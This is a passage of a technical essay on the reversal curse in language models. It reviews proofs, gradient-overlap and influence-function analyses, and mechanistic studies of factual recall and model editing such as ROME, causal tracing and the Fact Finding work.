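Training on these facts never uses the descriptions' input vectors, because descriptions appear only as answers. These vectors stay random (weight decay, if any, shrinks them all alike) and don't affect the other weights. We could therefore draw them after training and assign them to the descriptions in random order. Whatever name the network gives for a particular vector, that vector has a 1/n chance of belonging to the matching description. The expected share of correct reverse answers is thus at most 1/n,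 or 3.3% for thirty facts. By the same reasoning, the correct name is on average exactly as probable as a random one of the n, which is the strict definition of the reversal curse.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of layers, the nonlinear functions, the loss or the distribution of the data. It also holds when the model is trained on other facts in both orders, as long as the n descriptions never appear as inputs in that training.

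Under these assumptions, the argument proves that reverse recall can rise above chance only if training at some point uses B as an input. The identity bridge meets this condition, and experiments on deeper networks show that meeting it is sometimes enough. The argument does not prove that GPT-3 had to fail, because real descriptions consist of ordinary words that served as inputs throughout pretraining, and many models use the same vector for a token as input and as output.

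### Concepts without names

Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn to reverse facts when each entity is a single concept with its own trainable vector rather than a name made of several tokens.

They defined six pairs of inverse relations and two separate groups of entities. The two groups were in a ratio of five to three. Training included both directions of each fact about the first group, but only one randomly chosen direction of each fact about the second. The test used the other direction. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. It is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

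| Layers | 2,500 entities in first group | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

In the third column, where the model has 80,000 entities to choose from, guessing at random would score about 0.00015. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best test result among the saved versions of each model, which slightly inflates the scores but cannot explain a difference that large.

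Even one layer was enough. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorem about one-layer transformers, because the assumptions differ. The theorem assumes fixed one-hot vectors, a starting point of zero, and entities that never come first in training. Here the vectors are trainable, and an entity in the second group takes part in facts for several relations, each in a random direction. If it has one fact for each of the six pairs, the chance that it never comes first is 1 in 64. The theorem therefore applies to a particular kind of training set and model, not to one-layer transformers in general.

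### Names made of several tokens

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name. Each token belonged to ten entities, so only the combination was unique. With 50,000 entities in the first group, standard transformers now scored 0.0% in reverse, regardless of their depth or whether they used the same vectors for input and output.

The facts were of the same kind as before, and the entities still appeared as both subjects and answers. So when names have several tokens, it is not enough for an entity to serve as an input. Wang and Sun offer two conjectures about why.

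The first problem is called inconsistency. A transformer reads a name by combining its tokens into a vector for the entity in its lower layers, and it produces a name by forming another vector in its upper layers. Nothing forces these two vectors to be related, so what the model learns about Bob as an answer may not be available when Bob is the subject of a question.

The second is entanglement. When entities are single concepts, each has its own vector, and training can adjust one without touching the others. When a network computes the vectors from names, it can only adjust them by changing shared weights. Suppose an MLP layer produces the vectors a and b for two entities from hidden activations α and β. If those activations stay fixed, a training step of size η on its second weight matrix changes a by

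−η (α·α) ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the loss. The first term is the correction that a needs, and the second is a share of the correction meant for b. If α·α is 1 and α·β is 0.3, then 30% of b's correction leaks into a. This is the crosstalk of the linear memory again, except that here it disturbs the vectors themselves. Two people with similar names would have overlapping activations, and the distortion could build up from layer to layer.

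### Predicting a vector instead of a name

To test the first conjecture, Wang and Sun used a design based on JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), in which a model predicts a vector for what comes next instead of the tokens. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module predicts the answer's vector from the vectors for the subject and the relation. Training pushes the prediction closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. The same recognition module therefore produces an entity's vector whether the entity is the subject or the answer.

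The table lists the mean reciprocal rank for different depths, averaged over three random starts.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Reversal now worked, but less well in deeper models, as would be expected from entanglement. It also worked less well when more entities shared each token. With twenty entities per token instead of ten, reversal performance fell almost to zero in some of the deeper models.

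Wang and Sun then replaced the recognition module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time, so different names share few active units. This greatly improved reversal. A wider ordinary recognition module with nearly the same number of parameters helped only a little, so limited capacity was not the main problem. Memory layers did not improve reversal in standard transformers, which suggests that separating the entities helps only once the two roles share a vector.

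These results support the conjectures but do not settle them. The JEPA model differs from a standard transformer in both its loss and how it represents entities, and its task is easier because it ranks complete entities instead of spelling out names. The memory layer nearly returns to giving each entity its own vector, so its success partly repeats the experiment without names. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the design relies on knowing in advance where the concepts are, and that the memory layer would interfere if one entity had two names.

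### Order and relation

A deep network that cannot reverse "A is the father of B" might be failing to handle the reversed order of the names or the inverse relation between them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that proved the one-layer theorems, tried to separate these two causes in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*.

They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on short paragraphs about groups of three invented people. Some relations had an inverse, such as father and son, and others were symmetric, such as friend. Between 2,000 and 200,000 training groups had every relation stated in both directions. Another 500 groups had each relation stated in only one direction, and the test questions were about these groups.

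Models trained on statements such as "A is the father of B" were asked questions such as "Who is the son of A?" This question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in the same order, with B as the answer. With 2,000 training groups, 12-layer models got more than 95% of such questions right. Accuracy was far lower when the questions gave B and asked for A. This gap was about as large for symmetric relations as for inverse ones. There was almost no gap for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders, or for a diffusion model trained on the same data.

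Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the models understand inverse relations and fail only because of the order of the names. The claim about order is well supported, because "friend" is its own inverse, so a model that cannot name A as B's friend is not missing any knowledge about relations. The evidence that the models understand inverse relations is weaker. In the 500 test groups, whoever is named first in a statement about two people is always followed by the same second person. A model, even a linear memory, could therefore answer "Who is the son of A?" by ignoring the word "son" and naming the only person it has seen after A.

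The study also tested in-context reversal. Each prompt stated "A is the father of B" about people who were not in the training data, and the model had to complete "B is the son of". The 12-layer models almost always failed with 2,000 training groups but reached 95% accuracy with 10,000. Varied wording also mattered, since accuracy was 13.5% with 10,000 groups when each had only one paragraph. Pretrained GPT-2 scored 6% without the extra data, 38% with 30,000 groups and 99% with 50,000.

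Models with one layer reached only about 10%, while models with two or three could reach about 85%. The one-layer theorems don't cover this ability or its sudden appearance. The ability may be simple because, as the paper acknowledges, the prompt mentions only two people and the model just has to repeat the one who isn't B. But it shows that a model can learn to reverse facts in its prompt while still failing to reverse the ones in its weights.

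### Same data, different outcomes

In one experiment, deep transformers trained on multi-token names did reverse facts stored in their weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 12-layer models on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half the families, they left out every statement naming someone's father or mother but kept those naming sons and daughters. The models then had to name the missing parents.

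The researchers tried nine levels of weight decay with three random starts each. All 27 models learned the training data perfectly. With weight decay below 1, every model failed the test. At higher levels, some still failed and others reached nearly perfect test accuracy.

This task is easier than naming an invented celebrity. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last name, so the model can copy most of the answer from the question and only has to choose the right first name. The family name still leaves three possible fathers and three possible mothers, so the best models must have used more than the family name. Wang and Sun trained with a weight decay of 0.25, well below the level at which any of these models succeeded. Stronger weight decay might therefore have raised their score of 0.0%, but the two setups differ too much to assume that the same threshold applies.

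Kim and colleagues also looked for structure inside a model that succeeded and one that failed. They took the model's internal vectors for two people, s and o, and fitted a matrix M for each relation so that sᵀMo was close to 1 if the relation held between them and close to 0 otherwise. This is the bilinear model's score, applied to vectors from the middle of a deep network. In the successful model, these matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the best layers. Transposing a matrix reversed its relation, as in a linear memory, so the transposed matrix for "husband" worked for "wife". The model that failed had no such structure. The comparison suggests that the algebra of the linear memory can reappear inside a deep network that has learned more than a linear memory could, but it does not establish that the successful model uses these matrices to answer questions.

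Wu and colleagues are therefore right about closed forms for networks like these, but there is a stronger reason than the one they give. Some of the models differed only in their random starting weights, yet one could reverse facts and another could not. Even if we knew the statistics of the data exactly, no formula based only on them could give the weights of both models.

Their conclusion does not follow from this. Exact results on the reversal curse exist for bilinear models, for one-layer transformers and, if B is never an input, for networks of any depth. Theory cannot yet predict whether a deep transformer will learn to reverse facts when its training data does use B as an input. In the experiment with families, it cannot yet predict which of three random starts will succeed.

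## Measuring gradient overlap in a trained network

Theory cannot yet predict which deep transformers will learn to reverse facts, but we can calculate how one small training step on "A is B" would change a network's answer to the reverse query, given its current weights. This calculation is a form of linear regression, but it treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights instead of treating descriptions as a linear function of names.

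### Gradients as regression features

The prediction a + bX is linear in its weights, a and b. If the weights change slightly, the prediction changes by 1 times the change in a plus X times the change in b. The multipliers 1 and X are the regression's features and also the gradient of the prediction with respect to a and b.

A deep network is not linear in its weights, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Let θ be the list of all the weights, f(θ) one output of the network, and Δ a small change in the weights. Then

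f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·Δ,

where the gradient ∇f(θ) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. This is a linear regression with one feature per weight, so a large language model has billions of them.

A gradient descent step on the forward fact changes the weights by Δ = η∇log p(B | A), where η is the learning rate. Putting this into the formula, with log p(A | B) as the output, gives the first-order rule:

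change in log p(A | B) ≈ η ∇log p(A | B)·∇log p(B | A).

The inner product is the gradient overlap. The step makes the reverse answer more likely if the overlap is positive and less likely if it is negative. The error in the approximation is roughly proportional to η², so it is negligible for small enough steps.

The gradient overlap between two facts is the same whichever comes first. To first order, a step on "B is A" helps the forward query as much as a step on "A is B" helps the reverse query. The reversal curse then means that neither order helps the other, which fits the finding that language models fail with either order of training. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) reports roughly this symmetry in a small image classifier, where training on one picture affected the prediction for another about as much as training on the second affected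 the prediction for the first.

The rule gives a different result for a straight line. Suppose "Jimmy Carter" has the code 2.7 and his description 6.1. With half the squared error as the loss, a gradient step on the name changes the prediction for an input x by η times the error times (1 + 2.7x). The last factor is 8.29 for the name and 17.47 for the description, so the step moves the prediction for the description about twice as far. The line fails in reverse because forward training changes its reverse answers, whereas forward training seems to leave a language model's reverse answers unchanged.

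### Zero overlap in the one-hot model

In the bilinear model with one-hot tokens, a gradient step on "A is B" changes only row A of Θ, and the reverse query uses only row B, so the overlap is exactly zero.

With six tokens and all scores at zero, each token has a probability of 1/6. The overlap of the forward gradient with itself is (5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)² = 0.83. For a step size of 0.1, the rule predicts that log p(B | A) will rise by 0.083, which is correct to three decimal places. For a step size of 2, it predicts a rise of 1.67, but the true rise is 1.27. The rule also predicts no change in the reverse direction, which is correct for any step size.

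### How layers and embeddings can create overlap

In a deep network, the overlap is a sum of contributions from all the weight matrices. If h is the input to a matrix and δ measures how the log-probability responds to changes in the matrix's output, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product δhᵀ. Two examples with one position each therefore contribute

(h·h′)(δ·δ′).

For longer texts, each matrix's contribution is a sum over all pairs of positions. A matrix contributes most when its inputs are similar in the two examples and similar changes to its output would lower the loss on both.

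Coda-Forno and colleagues measured distances that give some evidence about the first factor. The MLP vectors they compared are the inputs to each layer's second matrix, and the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. This suggests that the position where the model gives its answer contributes little to the gradient overlap, but the distances don't cover the other positions or the factor δ·δ′.

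Embeddings can also connect the two directions if each token uses the same trainable vector e for both input and output. Suppose the score of B after A is e_AᵀMe_B for some matrix M, so the reverse score is e_BᵀMe_A. If M is symmetric, the two scores are equal, so moving the vectors to raise one also raises the other. If Mᵀ = −M, the scores are opposites, and raising one lowers the other. For a large random matrix, the two effects nearly cancel. The overlap from shared embeddings can therefore be positive, negative or close to zero.

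A positive overlap is also not enough for reverse recall. Training on invented celebrities might make every invented name more likely after every description, simply because the sentences have the same format. To test for a link between the right name A and the description B, we need to compare A with a wrong name A′:

η ∇[log p(A | B) − log p(A′ | B)]·∇log p(B | A).

Names with several tokens also complicate the measurement, because training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." teaches the model to write "Barrington" after "Daphne". This makes the full name more likely in many contexts, including after the film's title, without linking the name to the film. Measuring only the first token of the name would avoid this. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies a similar rule to models that refuse harmless requests, uses only the first token of each response, though to simplify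 the calculation.

### The neural tangent kernel

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the first-order change into three factors. After a step on the input x_u, the log-probabilities of all the tokens after another input x_o change by approximately

−η A K G.

G is the error on the training example, the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token. K is a table of inner products between the gradients of the scores on x_o and on x_u, with a row and a column for each token. A subtracts a weighted average, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

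Only K depends on both inputs. In the one-hot bilinear model, it is the identity matrix if the inputs are the same and all zeros if they differ. In image classifiers, it is rarely either of these. For example, training a network to recognize a handwritten 4 can also make it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two images have similar gradients.

K is called the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. This one became important when Jacot and colleagues showed that it stays the same throughout training in an infinitely wide network with suitable random starting weights, a result described in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). The linear approximation then holds for all of training, not just for one step.

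In that case, a deep network does have a closed form. For a single output and squared error, its prediction for a query q is

f(q) = f₀(q) + k(q)ᵀ(K + σI)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the network before training, and X and Y are the training inputs and targets. The vector k(q) lists the kernel values between q and each training input, and K now contains the values between all pairs of training inputs. The constant σ penalizes large changes. If k(q) is all zeros, f(q) = f₀(q), so training does not affect the answer. The linear memory gave the same result for a query orthogonal to every training input.

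Real networks have finite width, and their gradients can change a lot during pretraining. Fine-tuning might still come close to the linear case, because it starts from a trained network and often changes the weights only slightly.

### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a masked language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, with 16 or 64 examples of each class. They counted training as kernel behaviour only if the output was approximately linear in the weight changes and the gradients stayed nearly the same.

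Regression on the pretrained model's gradients performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behaviour. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning scored 89.7% on one set of film reviews and the regression scored 89.2%. On classifying types of question, fine-tuning scored 93.2% and the regression scored 77.8%. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and one was fairly lenient because it required the linear model to reproduce only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

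The wording of the task also mattered, and the regression did much better when the task resembled pretraining, with a blank to fill in such as "It was ____" after a review. Malladi and colleagues prove that such fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the pretrained model's error on the task shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, which leaves the model little to learn.

Invented facts do not meet this condition. Pretraining cannot teach a network what Daphne Barrington directed, so its initial error remains large however wide it is. The theorem therefore does not show that fine-tuning on the invented celebrities was nearly linear, and the classification experiments are only weak evidence that it was.

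One can also force fine-tuning to stay closer to its starting point. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and compared its outputs with those of a linear approximation. These are some of their results on film reviews:

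| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap from the linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Stronger penalties kept the weights closer to their starting values, but only the strong ones reduced the gap from the linear model. Weak penalties increased it, and the strongest also reduced accuracy. In the theory, which assumes squared error, the penalty that guarantees a good approximation is proportional to the pretrained model's initial error. Learning new facts would therefore need a stronger penalty than learning a task the model can almost do already.

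The optimizer matters too. Most language models train with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Malladi and colleagues approximate its early steps by keeping only the sign of each entry in the training gradient. The change in log p(A | B) is then proportional to

∇log p(A | B)·sign(∇log p(B | A)).

This overlap is no longer symmetric, so training on one order could help the second more than training on the second helps the first. It also gives tiny gradient entries as much weight as large ones. In the one-hot model, the overlap is still zero because the sign of zero is zero, but in a deep network the ordinary inner product may be a poor guide to what Adam does.

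Ren's analysis assumes only that a training example's relative influence on different inputs stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than a constant kernel. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses the same approach to suggest why some hallucinations become more common after fine-tuning. A model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned as the answer to another. If so, training can cause unwanted transfer between different questions even though it fails to transfer from a fact to its reverse.

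### Switching the order in models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated something close to gradient overlap in four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much the log-probability of an answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given text. In its classical form, the estimate is

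∇log p(answer | prompt)·H⁻¹∇log p(text),

up to a constant that depends on the size of the training set. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction around the final weights. Dividing by it allows larger changes in directions where the loss is flat. If H were the identity matrix, the influence would be the gradient overlap.

H is far too large to compute for a language model and may not have an inverse, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation. In the 810-million-parameter model, the texts with the highest plain gradient overlap had no noticeable relationship to the question, while those with the highest corrected influence clearly shared words with it. Plain overlap can therefore be a poor way to find the training examples that matter to a pretrained model.

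When they looked for texts that influenced the answer "George Washington" to a prompt about the first US president, the top results consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they made up a country and its president. They used the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the answer "Zorald Pfaff", and estimated the influence of various sentences without training the model on them.

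Sentences that put the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much lower influence. Deleting the office from that sentence made essentially no difference, so its remaining influence came from the name alone. Measurements of gradient overlap need this kind of control to separate a link between two entities from a general increase in the probability of a name. Sentences about gleem, an invented substance made of hydrogenium and oxium, showed the same pattern.

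The order also mattered for translation. The texts with the most influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation mostly contained English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that switching the languages reduced the influence at least tenfold, although the fall is smaller in the example they print:

| Text added to the training data | Influence | Increase in the answer's probability |
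|---|---|---|
| English followed by Mandarin | 0.116 | 12% |
| Mandarin followed by English | 0.030 | 3% |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 | 2% |

The influence falls by a factor of about four when the English comes second instead of first. After subtracting the 0.020 that the Mandarin text accounts for alone, the contribution from adding the English falls about tenfold, from 0.096 to 0.010.

These estimates cover only the MLP weights, so they would miss any overlap in attention layers or shared embeddings. They also describe small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear changes that their method cannot detect. Berglund and colleagues fill part of this gap, because they fine-tuned models and found that reverse recall still failed.

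### Comparing a fact with its reverse

A more direct test is to calculate the gradients for a fact and its reverse in the same network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports a positive correlation between gradients from a test of this kind on LLaDA. The correlation is a cosine similarity, which is the overlap divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It includes every trainable weight, not just the column of the table that the theorem covers. The one-layer diffusion models also gave positive values.

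This does not settle what happens in left-to-right models, because in both diffusion tasks the model predicts A given B. The most direct test of the account would be to measure the overlap between the gradients of log p(B | A) and log p(A | B) in a left-to-right model at several points in training, and compare it with the overlap for wrong names.

### Overlap that appears during training

Repeating the measurement matters because an overlap that starts at zero may not stay zero. The identity bridge from Ma and colleagues is an example. Each token has an input vector v and an output vector u, and the score of y after x is u_y·v_x. All the vectors start small and random.

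Suppose A is Alice and B is her husband, Bob. The forward fact mainly trains v_A and u_B, while the reverse score is u_A·v_B, so the initial gradient overlap is close to zero. Training on "The name of Alice is Alice" moves u_A towards v_A, and training on the forward fact moves u_B towards v_A, so u_A and u_B come to point in similar directions. A training step on "The name of Bob is Bob" then raises Alice's score after Bob relative to the scores of other wives. Training has therefore created an overlap between this statement and the reverse query, which a linear approximation based on the starting weights would miss.

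Larger networks change in similar ways. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that standard methods are wrong to treat one example's influence on another as fixed, because networks learn in distinct stages and influence changes between them. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* describes a small network learning modular arithmetic, in which changes in the kernel track grokking, a sudden shift from memorizing examples to solving new ones. The initial overlap might therefore have been a poor predictor of which models would learn to reverse facts in the experiment with invented families, where some did and others did not.

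Even an accurate measurement would describe the failure more than explain it. In the one-hot model, we know the overlap is zero because the two facts use different rows. In a deep transformer, a value near zero could mean that the two facts produce different inputs to each layer, that they require different changes to that layer's output, or that positive and negative contributions cancel out.

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on depth, similar to the inconsistency that Wang and Sun proposed. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would change how the lower layers represent Pfaff and how the upper layers produce the office, whereas the reverse query needs the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to produce Pfaff. This is plausible, but the influence estimates do not test it, because they show that switching the order removes most of the influence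 without identifying which layers are responsible.

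## Looking inside the network: why mechanistic accounts are often preferred

Finding out which layers make reversal fail requires experiments on the trained network. A mechanistic account identifies the parts of a network that carry out a behaviour, and researchers test it by intervening on those parts, for example by switching one off. Neel Nanda made the best-known argument of this kind about the reversal curse soon after Berglund and colleagues published their results.

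### A lookup that runs one way

Nanda's example is Tom Cruise's mother. To complete "Tom Cruise's mother is", a network must recognize one name among all possible inputs and connect it to one name among all possible outputs. He sketches how a transformer could do this:

1. An early attention head copies information about "Tom" to the position of "Cruise".
2. A neuron, which is a single unit in an MLP layer, becomes active if the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom".
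3. The neuron adds a vector that makes "Mary" the next output and marks "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" as the ones after it.
4. Late attention heads carry "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" forward to the positions where the model needs them.

The output of an MLP layer for an input vector x has a suitable form for this:

Σ ReLU(k·x + c) v, summed over all the neurons in the layer.

Each neuron has a key k and a threshold c, which determine when it activates, and a value v, which it adds to the output. Suppose one entry of x is 1 when the current token is "Cruise" and another is 1 when the previous token is "Tom". If a neuron adds these two entries and subtracts a threshold of 1, its activation is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 for "Tom Cruise" and ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 for "Tom Hanks".

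After "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the same neuron outputs ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0, so it has no effect on the answer. Its gradient there is also zero, so it adds nothing to the gradient overlap between the two directions. The reverse query needs another neuron, with a key that matches "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and a value that promotes "Tom", and training on the forward fact doesn't create one. Nanda also points out that transformers process a name differently as an input than as an output, since early layers and keys handle inputs while values and late layers handle outputs.

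Without the ReLU and the threshold, the formula becomes Σ (k·x)v, the linear memory. Nanda's argument is therefore close to the weight asymmetry Zhu and colleagues derived later. He gave no proof or measurements, so whether real networks store facts this way is an empirical question.

### What the keys and values contain

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. The patterns mostly concerned wording in the lower layers, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and meaning in the upper layers, where one neuron responded to descriptions of television shows.

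One way to interpret the values is to treat each value vector as if it were the model's final output and check whether its top token matches the word that followed the passage with the highest activation. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but in later layers the match rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

These results support the idea that some neurons form a one-way link from a pattern in the preceding text to a prediction about what comes next. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron, so the results don't support the idea of one neuron per fact. The test for patterns was also lenient, since a pattern needed to appear in only three of the 25 passages.

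### Tracing a fact through the layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal vectors. Then they add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes the correct answer, "Seattle", less likely. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one saved vector. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries information the answer depends on.

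Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues conclude that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

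Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there to the answer. They studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and found three steps:

- Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. When the researchers decoded this vector into its 50 top words, nearly half came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%.
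- Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt. Preventing this lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
- Attention heads then extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject in these later layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The last step matters because the right answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector before extraction. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 study of factual recall, also describes heads that use only the relation and raise the scores of attributes that suit that relation. A shared relation vector acts similarly in the linear memory, where it shifts every answer equally.

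To answer the forward query, the early layers must therefore produce "Apple" as an attribute of Beats Music. To answer the reverse query, they would have to produce "Beats Music" as an attribute of Apple, which is a different input. This fits Nanda's argument and the inconsistency that Wang and Sun proposed. But both tracing studies examined forward recall, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Neither study examined the inside of a network while it was failing a reverse query, so applying their results to the reversal curse is an inference.

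### Editing a fact by least squares

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by writing new facts into a single layer. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second matrix W of a middle MLP layer as a linear memory. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The key k* is the layer's activation at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over random preceding texts. The value v* is an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris". They find v* by gradient descent with all the weights fixed.

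Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. ROME chooses the new matrix Ŵ that will

minimize |ŴK − V|² subject to Ŵk* = v*.

This is a linear regression with one constraint. The new fact must fit exactly, while the old ones fit as well as possible. If W is already the least-squares fit to the old facts, the solution is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where C = KKᵀ.

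Multiplying by k* gives v*. If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, the formula is one gradient step on the linear memory, with a step size that removes the whole error.

Otherwise, C protects existing facts by reducing changes in directions that many keys share. Suppose keys have two entries, C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and k* = (1, 1). An unrelated key (1, 0) then receives only 1% of the change made for k*, compared with 50% if C were the identity.

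C consists of second moments, the type of statistic that Wu and colleagues considered an obstacle. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. This works because they apply regression to vectors inside one layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The whole model still has no closed form, and they need gradient descent even to find v*.

The formula also predicts what happens to a reverse query. For any key q, the edit changes the layer's output by

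(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹q) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Nothing changes unless the query produces a key that overlaps with k*. Plug-in reversal isn't possible here, because keys and values have different lengths. In the model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied, a key in this sense has 4,096 entries and a value has 1,024. The earlier layers instead compute a new key for a reverse query.

In tests on 7,500 false facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially all cases after an edit, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the original answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse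 takes two edits.

A successful edit shows that a layer can hold an association, but not that the layer held the original. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that editing layers other than those where tracing locates a fact can also change that fact. Nanda has since described ROME as inserting a louder fact that drowns out the old one.

### Asking edited models in reverse

*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) measures how well edits transfer to reversed questions. For example, one edit tells the model that Paris is the capital of England. The reverse question asks for the capital of England, and the correct answer after the edit is Paris instead of London. The test includes only examples where the model originally gave the old answer, so every model scored zero on the reverse questions before editing. The table lists results for Llama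 3 with eight billion parameters.

| Method | Forward | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, a newer editor | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The open questions are the closest match to a reverse query, because a model can answer the yes-or-no questions by recalling the edited fact in its original direction.

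Unlike the facts about invented celebrities, these edits conflict with facts the model has already learned, such as London being the capital of England. A forward edit does not remove that knowledge, so "London" could remain the top answer even if "Paris" became more likely. But Xu and colleagues also measured probabilities, and most methods left the desired reverse answer no more likely than before, or made it less likely. The old knowledge may also explain why IKE succeeded only about half the time, since most of its failures gave the original answer.

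### Five layers that resisted explanation

If a model stores a fact as an entry in a lookup table, researchers should be able to find that entry. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do this by studying how Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers, 2 to 6. Two earlier attention layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name, and later attention heads extract the sport. The five MLP layers, together with a simple linear readout, gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names.

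The lookup has to be nonlinear. The vector that enters these layers is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. For any linear function f of that sum,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

A linear layer that associates the two real players with basketball must, on average, associate the two swapped names with it just as strongly. The same constraint prevented the linear network from using its selector.

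The third post in the Google DeepMind series tests two explanations of how the layers solve this problem. One was that individual neurons recognize combinations of names in a single step, as in Nanda's sketch. Its predictions failed:

- The layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance.
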